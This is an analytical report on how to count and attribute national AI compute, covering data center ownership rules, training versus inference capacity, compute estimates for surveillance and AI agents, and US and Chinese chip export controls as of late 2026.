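The European Union has slightly more AI-equipped regions on its territory than the United States, but foreign companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27, because European providers run only six in total. US companies run at least 61 of the 106 AI-equipped regions outside the United States.

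The third level is the most lopsided. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford analysis, attributes over 95% of the world's AI accelerators to US chipmakers and finds that only the United States and China have any from domestic suppliers. The census did not count chips, so the 95% is best read as a share of locations, not of computing power.

ITPro quotes the paper as finding that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet the strictest standard, which requires both a domestic location and a domestic provider. This result is partly due to the census covering only nine providers. If a domestic company outside those nine ran all of a country's data centers, the country would meet the standard in reality but have no AI compute in the census.

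The two censuses also don't reliably show change over time. Between 2023 and the later count, China fell from 27 regions to 22, and Argentina, Chile and Peru each fell from one to none. Providers may have retired old GPUs, or the later census may have counted different chips. Either explanation is more likely than a large fall in China's compute during a building boom.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

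Richardson and colleagues studied operators using individual projects instead of cloud regions. They searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand, which gave them 775 projects in 123 countries. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud service from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Chip counts were disclosed for few projects, so they used investment as a proxy for compute.

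| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies tend to run the largest projects, so an unweighted count would badly understate their role.

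US companies' share could be higher than the headline figure of 48%, because the last row contains projects with no identified operator. The share would stay at 48% if US companies operated none of those projects and rise to 84% if they operated all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. The 48% is therefore close to a minimum for this sample. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%. The share of domestic operators is much less certain, at anywhere from 11% to 47%. The data show that US companies operate much of the world's foreign compute, but they don't establish that domestic companies operate very little.

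Correcting other weaknesses in the sample could lower the US share. Chinese projects are poorly documented. The standard search question also mentioned sovereign compute projects and "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more American cloud projects than a neutral question would. The $360 billion of investment includes planned projects, and many projects had no known value. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

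Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, by location or through an American operator. They took an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added the US-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%

The 54% describes large data centers of every kind, so it is probably too low for AI. Epoch AI's customs-based figures put 72% of AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. If US companies operate 56% of that 18%, and none of the compute in China, the result is higher:

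0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) = 0.82, or 82%

Using 81% instead of 56%, the share of compute over which the US government has a legal claim rises to 87%. Some of those claims would be hard to enforce.

Where work takes place and the nationality of the company involved also differ in the rest of the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study from November, divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data center capacity. It records whether each country takes part through companies headquartered there or through work on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements and Vietnamese companies to one, but Vietnam hosts four elements, including chip assembly and testing, while Switzerland hosts only one.

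Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link establishes government control. Their counts also don't reflect size, since an element counts once even if ten companies supply it. Switzerland's nine elements therefore show the range of its companies' activities, not their weight in the market.

### Stargate UAE under each rule

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion project in Abu Dhabi and the first phase of the planned 5-gigawatt campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42 has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is now commissioning them. If they eventually hold only GB200 chips, they will have 200 × 1,210, or about 242,000 H100-equivalents. The five rules credit that compute as follows:

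| Rule | Who it follows | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The site in Abu Dhabi | UAE |
| Owner of the buildings | G42 | UAE |
| Operator | G42 with several US companies | Shared |
| Tenant | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Mostly the United States |
| Chip vendor | Nvidia | United States |

The Emirati government has power over the site because it is on Emirati territory, but the government must also defend it. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Iranian attacks in March that damaged two Amazon data centers in the country. In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. Officials are now considering spreading the later phases across several sites and putting some of them underground, although G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

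The owner rule also points to the Emirati state, more directly than it would in most countries, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. However, the rule credits the UAE only if the analyst goes by who owns the buildings. If the analyst goes by who owns the chips inside them, and that is an American partner, the rule credits the United States.

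The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. A dataset with one column for the operator's nationality cannot record this shared operation well. According to the same announcement, the compute is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so the direct tenants will be mostly American, though their customers may be Emirati. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed project could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

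The vendor rule assigns the site to the United States, which also licenses the chip exports. The US government used this leverage before the site had any chips. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips and other US technology.

Recording this site's operator as US or domestic would noticeably change the findings of Richardson and colleagues, because the site's cost equals a twelfth of all the investment in their dataset. Adding it as a US-operated project would raise the US share of investment from 48% to 52%, while adding it as a domestic one would lower that share to 44%.

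### When owner and user are companies in the same country

The country to which Stargate UAE is assigned depends on the rule used. Colossus 1 in Memphis counts as American under every rule, because its site, owner, tenant and chip vendor are all American, even though different companies own and use it. SpaceX owns the cluster, which xAI built, and rents it to Anthropic.

Comparisons of companies change a lot depending on whether chips are assigned to their owner or their user. If the cluster still has the 200,000 chips it had in March 2025, a table of owners credits SpaceX with all of them, while a table of users credits Anthropic with the ones it rents. The table of users is better for judging which company can train a stronger model this year, and the table of owners is better for judging who decides what happens to the chips when the lease expires. SpaceX could then take them back for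 its own AI work or rent them to someone else.

### Choosing a rule

Assigning data centers by location best suits a regulator that wants to inspect them or audit training runs, because its officials can enforce their decisions within its territory. It also best suits studies of electricity demand or of the damage a war could do.

A health ministry worried about who could read its patients' records needs to consider both the country where the data center is located and the operator's home country, since either country's law might apply. The operator is also the first party to examine when the concern is a sudden loss of service.

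Estimates of which companies or countries can develop frontier models should assign data centers to the tenant, because rented chips train models just as well as owned ones. They should report the length of the lease alongside the number of chips, since a lab with a one-year lease is in a much weaker position than one with a ten-year lease. Assigning data centers to the owner is better for studies of investment and profit. The vendor's nationality matters most for exposure to export controls over the next few years, and for nearly every country the vendor will be American.

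It is best to record all five parties for each site and choose the rule for assigning sites to countries afterwards. The dataset needs separate columns for the owner of the chips and the owner of the building, and a way to divide a site among joint operators. Sites with unknown operators should stay in the total as a separate category, so that readers can see how much the result would change if all of those operators were foreign.

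## Separating the compute that trains models from the compute that runs them

Even when every data center has been assigned to a country, a national compute total combines the capacity to train models with the capacity to run them. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of linked chips for months. A finished model can run at many smaller sites and, at higher cost, on older chips. If two countries each have 200,000 H100-equivalents, one on a single campus and the other at forty sites of 5,000, both could serve millions of users, but only the first could attempt a large training run.

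### Why the two jobs need different hardware

During training, thousands of chips work on different parts of the same calculation and have to combine their results after every step, so a slow connection delays the whole cluster. Inference requests are independent, and each needs only the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. A hundred scattered sites can therefore serve about a hundred times as many people as one site.

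A country's largest linked site is a better guide to its training capacity than its total stock of compute. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the computing capacity of the current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, so by this measure China is further behind the United States than its total stock suggests. The measure somewhat understates training capacity, because developers can also link neighboring campuses.

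Memory matters most for inference. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, 141 for the H200 and 180 for the newer B200. Holding the model therefore takes at least seven H100s, four H200s or three B200s, not counting the memory needed for users' text. Yet an H200 counts as only one H100-equivalent, because it does arithmetic no faster than an H100.

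Links between chips also affect inference when a model is too big for one chip. Nvidia's GB300 racks connect 72 chips closely enough that they can work almost like one large chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. One GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once and one H200 could run 1.4, a 41-fold difference, although the chips' peak 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of only about 2.5.

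Older chips fall furthest behind newer ones on the largest models. Nvidia reports that the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt is up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. These are best-case figures from a company that earns money when customers replace old chips. Still, a country with only older chips can run small models cheaply but will struggle to run large ones for many people.

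### How developers divide their compute

The best evidence on how compute is split between training and inference comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A country that wants to develop a frontier model therefore needs much more compute than one successful training run uses.

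Epoch's median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division at the end of 2025. That is roughly half of the 12 million then operating worldwide. If all five split their compute between R&D and other uses as OpenAI did, only about a quarter of the world's operating compute was going to R&D at these labs. Nobody has published a comparable split for a country.

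Compute moves more easily from training to inference than the other way. When a training run ends, the developer can load finished models onto the same chips and start serving customers the same day. Scattered inference sites can't simply become a training cluster, because they lack fast links to one another. They can still do some training work, such as small experiments or the stages in which the model generates answers to large numbers of questions. An analyst can therefore count a training cluster as possible inference capacity, but should not count every inference chip as possible training capacity.

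### Reading everything a population writes

One reason to separate the two is to see how much compute a government would need to watch its own population. Suppose a model reads everything that 50 million people write, under these assumptions:

- Each person produces 10,000 tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 7,500 English words.
- The model has 30 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token.
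- Each active parameter requires two operations per token.
- An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak and achieves 30% of that, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

The calculation is then:

50 million × 10,000 = 5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day

5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 30 billion = 3 × 10²² operations a day

3 × 10²² ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,200 H100s

For comparison, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Spread over 100 days on the same chips, it would need:

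5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 195,000 H100s

The training run takes as many operations as 46 years of reading. At the $34,000 per chip implied by Megaspeed's imports, the chips for reading would cost about $40 million and those for training about $6.6 billion. The training figure is also out of date, because Grok 4 appeared in July 2025 and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After another year of that growth, a training run would need nearly a million H100s for 100 days.

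Marenia, the invented country with 60,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents, could do the reading with 2% of its compute or less. It could not repeat the Grok 4 training run in 100 days, even if all its chips were on one campus. Spreading the run over a year would require only about 53,000 H100s, but by then frontier training compute would have grown another fivefold.

### Allowing for the cost of writing

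The reading estimate is too low if the model also has to write summaries or reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), writing is less efficient because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. When reading, the model can process all the tokens of a message in parallel, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

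An H100 running a 30-billion-parameter model for 16 requests at a time would use only about 3% of its peak arithmetic speed. If all the parameters are active and stored at one byte each, the chip must read 30 gigabytes of weights from memory to produce one token for each request. An H100's peak memory speed is 3.35 terabytes per second, but when Epoch fitted its calculations to 111 real tests on Nvidia chips, it found that the chips achieved about 30% of their peak. At that rate, about 1 terabyte per second, each pass through the weights takes 30 milliseconds, and the chip generates about 530 tokens per second across the 16 requests.

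At 3%, writing a token takes ten times as many chips as reading one. The table varies this and the other assumptions:

| Assumptions for 50 million people | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | 1,200 |
| Utilization of 65% instead of 30% | 540 |
| 50,000 tokens read per person | 5,900 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 12,000 |
| 1,000 tokens also written per person | 2,300 |
| 10,000 tokens also written per person | 13,000 |
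| 300 billion active parameters, 50,000 tokens read and 5,000 written | 117,000 |

Reading becomes comparable to training only when several assumptions are worse at the same time. The 3% is also pessimistic for surveillance, because most messages can wait a few hours, so the operator can process more of them at once. With 64 requests at a time, the same chip would reach about 13%. Another common method uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch says this can triple the speed of writing.

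The compute needed for a fixed task also shrinks each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of chips needed would probably fall more slowly. If the number needed for this reading did fall 13-fold, it would drop from 1,200 H100s to about 90 after a year.

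### Running a million agents

Administrative work takes far more compute per task than reading messages. An agent that handles a benefits claim has to read the file, look up the rules, use other software and write a decision. The following estimate assumes:

- A million agents run at the same time, each writing 35 tokens per second without a pause.
- They use Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.
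- They read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write.
- They run on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips.

Epoch AI calculates that the 3.4 million such chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write about 6 billion tokens per second at this ratio. A million agents would write 35 million tokens per second, or 0.6% of that total, so they would need about 20,000 chips, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. That number of H100-equivalents is about forty times the base case for reading.

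The number of chips needed depends heavily on how much text each agent has to keep in view. The same agents need about 6,000 chips if they read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and about 240,000 chips if they read 128,000. Epoch's calculation assumes that the model processes all its input afresh for each request, which overstates the number of chips agents need. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), who built a benchmark for coding agents, report that such agents can reuse more than 95% of their earlier text from memory.

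| Setup for a million simultaneous agents | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens read per 1,000 written | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 read per 1,000 written | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 read per 1,000 written | 240,000 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia's agent test on GB300s | 17,000 | 44,000 |
| Nvidia's agent test on H200s | 710,000 | 710,000 |

Nvidia's result for the GB300 is close to the middle estimate from Epoch's calculation. The last row shows that H100-equivalents can be a badly misleading measure of how many agents a country can run. By that test, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about 140,000 agents if its chips were H200s and about 2.3 million if they were GB300s.

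The number of agents that a supply of chips can run depends about as much on the choice of model as on the age of the chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated that these chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only tens to hundreds of millions on the most capable models. Agents on the most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, so this range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents.

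A top model therefore needs roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model in Nvidia's test needs about as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million agents on top models would take 200,000 to 1 million GB300s, or 500,000 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

But a government may not need a million agents at once. About 240,000 agents running around the clock would match the working hours of a million officials, though not necessarily the quality of their work. The government could also keep its officials and give them AI tools. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. A million officials who used Kimi K2.6 as heavily would need about 6,600 chips if the work were spread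 evenly over the day, or about 20,000 if it were all done in eight office hours.

The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its compute measured in 8-bit operations, the usual unit. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate is global, and a national version would require data on which generations of chips each country has. Countries that export controls keep from buying new chips have probably gained much less.

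### Which capacity gives a government power

The arithmetic supports the view that modest inference capacity is enough for monitoring and routine administration. A government that wants to find critics among 50 million people needs only a model that can understand ordinary messages, not the world's best one. It can download such a model, since the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the closed ones in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Following up on suspects would require little additional compute. If the model flagged 1% of the population every day and an AI agent spent an hour on each case, about 21,000 agents would be running at any time, which would take under 400 GB300s.

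The opposing view is that training capacity matters more because it determines who has the best models, and so which countries depend on others. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI to combat aircraft. A country that buys its jets abroad may have a strong air force, but it relies on a foreign partner until it can design and build its own. They propose measuring AI sovereignty by the share of a country's compute that is its own and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. A country full of domestic data centers that run only foreign models would score high on the first measure and zero on the second. Clancy and Naugle have not yet calculated these notional measures for any country.

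The comparison with jets fits rivalry between states better than a government's control over its own citizens. An old fighter is of little use against a much newer one, but most citizens have nothing comparable to a state's surveillance system, so a government may be able to watch them well enough with last year's model. That would change if citizens had better models than their government and used them to organize or hide their communications. Also, unlike a jet, which soon needs spare parts, a downloaded model keeps working without its developer.

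Inference compute is the first capacity to examine when assessing a government's hold over its population, but the national total is a poor measure of that hold because nearly any country with a large AI data center has the 1,200 H100s needed for the base case. Governments differ in whether they can collect the messages, whether they have the legal power to use them, and whether [officials can direct the machines] without a company's consent.

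Training capacity and very large-scale inference both matter more for the coup scenario, in which a small group has much better AI than everyone else. Inference matters because replacing a million officials with the best available agents could take more compute than most countries have. An analyst should therefore report at least three numbers for each country: the size of its largest linked site, its total stock by chip generation, and the number of agents this stock could run on a named model.

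## Reading export rules and chip licenses as signs of access

How many AI agents a country can run depends heavily on whether it can buy the newest chips. For most countries, US export controls determine this, because American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. The rules are public and change on known dates, so they are a convenient proxy for access. But they show only what a country is allowed to buy, and it might buy less or get chips some other way.

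### What counts as a restricted chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the number format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

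990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

The 8-bit format gives the same result, so dividing any TPP figure by 15,840 converts it to H100-equivalents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the limits. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800; the H100's is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP per square millimeter of chip) of at least 5.92. Without that second test, a seller could replace one large chip with several small, dense ones. A milder category covers weaker chips, mostly those with a TPP of at least 2,400.

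Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just under these limits. It can do about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. But TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to inference. In April 2025 the US government also began requiring licenses for chips with the H20's memory speed.

### How a license works

The exporter applies to BIS and describes the chips, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, starting from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption (case-by-case review). They can attach conditions, such as a duty to screen the data center's customers.

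US law also applies to chips made in Taiwanese factories, because those factories use American technology. The law also covers resale to another country and transfer to a new user in the same country.

The buyer's nationality matters as well as the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever its data center is. Two data centers in Malaysia can therefore have different export status if only one belongs to such a company. The requirement dates from November 2023.

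### The AI Diffusion Rule

The clearest attempt to rank countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a license for advanced chips worldwide and then divided destinations into three groups:

- Close allies: 18 destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
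- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. Applications faced a presumption of denial.
- Everyone else, including India, Switzerland, the UAE, and EU members such as Poland and Portugal. Large orders needed a license, and each country had a cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A country buying newer chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them, at about 20,000 GB200s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances.

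| Limit in the rule | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The last two rows describe a permission that companies could apply for if they met strict security requirements. Chips they bought under it did not count toward the country cap, and several companies in one country could hold the permission. With three of them, a country in the middle group could have reached about 1 million H100s by 2027, twenty times its cap. BIS set the company limits to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

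Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a broader permission to build data centers almost anywhere. With it, they could place up to 7% of their total AI compute in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all those countries combined. US companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American hyperscaler with 3 million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 in Poland, more than four times Poland's cap.

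Summarizing the rule by its caps therefore badly understates what it would have allowed. The rule also placed no new limits on using American models through apps or APIs.

### What replaced it

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's account, reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the diffusion rule requirements due to start on May 15, 2025, and promised a replacement. But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026. A dataset built from the legal text alone would show country caps for those eighteen months, although the caps never restricted a shipment. Coders should record whether an agency enforces a rule as well as what the rule requires.

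The United States went back to its older license requirements and negotiated with individual governments instead of ranking all countries again. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), finally rescinded the old ranking rule and added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. US-headquartered companies can still ship chips to their own data centers in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

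Malaysia's status shows how unstable such a variable can be. Most buyers there needed no license in 2024. Malaysia became subject to a cap on paper in January 2025 and was effectively unrestricted again in May. Its own companies have needed licenses since November 2026.

### Gulf deals: announced, approved and delivered

Figures for the Gulf states variously count planned, authorized and delivered chips, and these amounts can differ by a factor of ten or more. In May 2025, press reports described a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100s. Microsoft said the same month that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, or about 6,800 H100s.

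Since July 2026, many buyers in the UAE have had no numerical limit on AI chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and American firms operating there such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licenses for the chips. The Commerce Department's reasons included the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments in the United States, so the change reflects diplomacy as much as the security of Emirati data centers.

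Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain announced plans in 2025 for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. It received the same authorization as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. That authorization covers several times fewer chips than the plan, and it does not show that any arrived.

The newest deal, with Qatar, is larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) valued it at tens of billions of dollars. (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.) According to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), the deal allows 300,000 advanced chips, six times the number of H100s allowed under the old cap. The 500,000 in the headline also includes more than 200,000 chips that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030. Those chips are only planned, so an analyst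 should not add them to Qatar's approved total.

### H20 and H200 sales to China

A buyer's own government can block chips that the supplier's government has approved. The United States began licensing sales of H20 chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

Much the same happened with the faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls below both limits. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Shipments of a chip to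 China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had the full allowance, the approved volume would be 1 million chips. By November, several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. If "several" means five, together they had received about 5% of the approved volume.

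Another 600,000 or so H200s were in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had passed American controls but not Chinese ones. By the end of 2025, China had legally acquired or made 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and counting the Hong Kong chips as delivered would raise that total by half.

The figure of 600,000 chips also needs checking against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either most of the chips were not part of that quarter's sales or the count is wrong. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without saying why or for how long, so the approved volume may never arrive.

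### Renting restricted chips from abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose imports didn't match its inspected chips, sold such access.

The November rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center if the exporter knows that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP:

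12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

That is too little to train a frontier model and less than the 1,200 H100s needed to read everything that 50 million people write, so the rule also restricts inference. The rule counts sites that share work over a network together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. It also covers data centers that change customers after the chips arrive. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or face limits on future chip purchases.

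The exception for systems that recommend products or posts will make compliance harder to measure. A social media company can use the same chips for recommendations and for a language model at different times, and outsiders can't see which is running. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

Congress may write the policy into law. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's blog post, notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same loophole, by 369 votes to 22. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. A dataset should not count bills toward a country's legal status until they become law.

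### China's draft controls

China is preparing its own export controls, which would affect countries that depend on Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes an October 16 draft that covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data center, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

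Each country therefore needs a separate status for each supplier. Brazil, for example, now needs US licenses for chips, while a Brazilian ministry that wanted a private copy of a closed Chinese model might soon need China's approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until China's draft rules are final, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

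### Turning the rules into data

Each row of a dataset should describe one supplier government, one destination, one class of chip and one period. These fields cover most of what an analyst needs:

- Legal status: 0 if no license is necessary, 1 if only named companies are exempt, 2 for case-by-case review, and 3 for a presumption of denial.
- Volume: separate columns for chips announced, approved and delivered. An empty cell means that no figure exists, and a zero means that there is evidence of no deliveries.
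- License holder: how much of the approved volume goes to companies of the host country and how much to foreign operators.
- Conditions: a yes or no for each requirement, such as customer screening or a limit on where the chips may go.
- Ease of revocation: who can withdraw the permission and how much notice they must give.

Coded this way, four cases look as follows in early December 2026:

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | China (H200) |
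|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Announced | 500,000 a year | Several hundred thousand | 300,000 | (empty) |
| Approved | No limit for named companies | 35,000 | 300,000 | Up to 1 million |
| Delivered | At least 6,800 H100-equivalents | (empty) | (empty) | Tens of thousands |
| Main condition | Buyer is on the approved list | Security and reporting | Up to 200,000 for US-owned sites | Testing, screening and volume limit |
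| Who can stop shipments | United States | United States | United States | United States or China |

Approvals for Saudi Arabia are given in GB300s and those for China in H200s, so they need to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. If all 300,000 chips for Qatar were as fast as GB300s, they would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

Ease of revocation is the hardest field to code. The UAE's exemption looks more secure than a license, which can expire, but BIS can change either quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. A simple measure is the shortest notice the supplier has given for a comparable change, here three days.

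### How well export status predicts access

Permission to buy chips is a weak guide to how many a country buys. If each of the roughly 150 countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group had filled its cap of 50,000 H100s, they would have had 7.5 million in total. According to Epoch AI's customs-based shares, all countries outside the United States and China, including the close allies, had about 18% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 3.6 million. For most countries, money, electricity or demand must have been a tighter limit than the cap would have been. The cap might have restricted a country like Marenia, which has 60,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents, although chips that arrived before the rule or belonged to approved companies would not have counted toward it.

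China is the main country where legal status and licensed deliveries understate access. Smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, far more than the licensed H200s known to have reached its large internet companies. An analyst who used only those two signs would miss most of the restricted chips in China and all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

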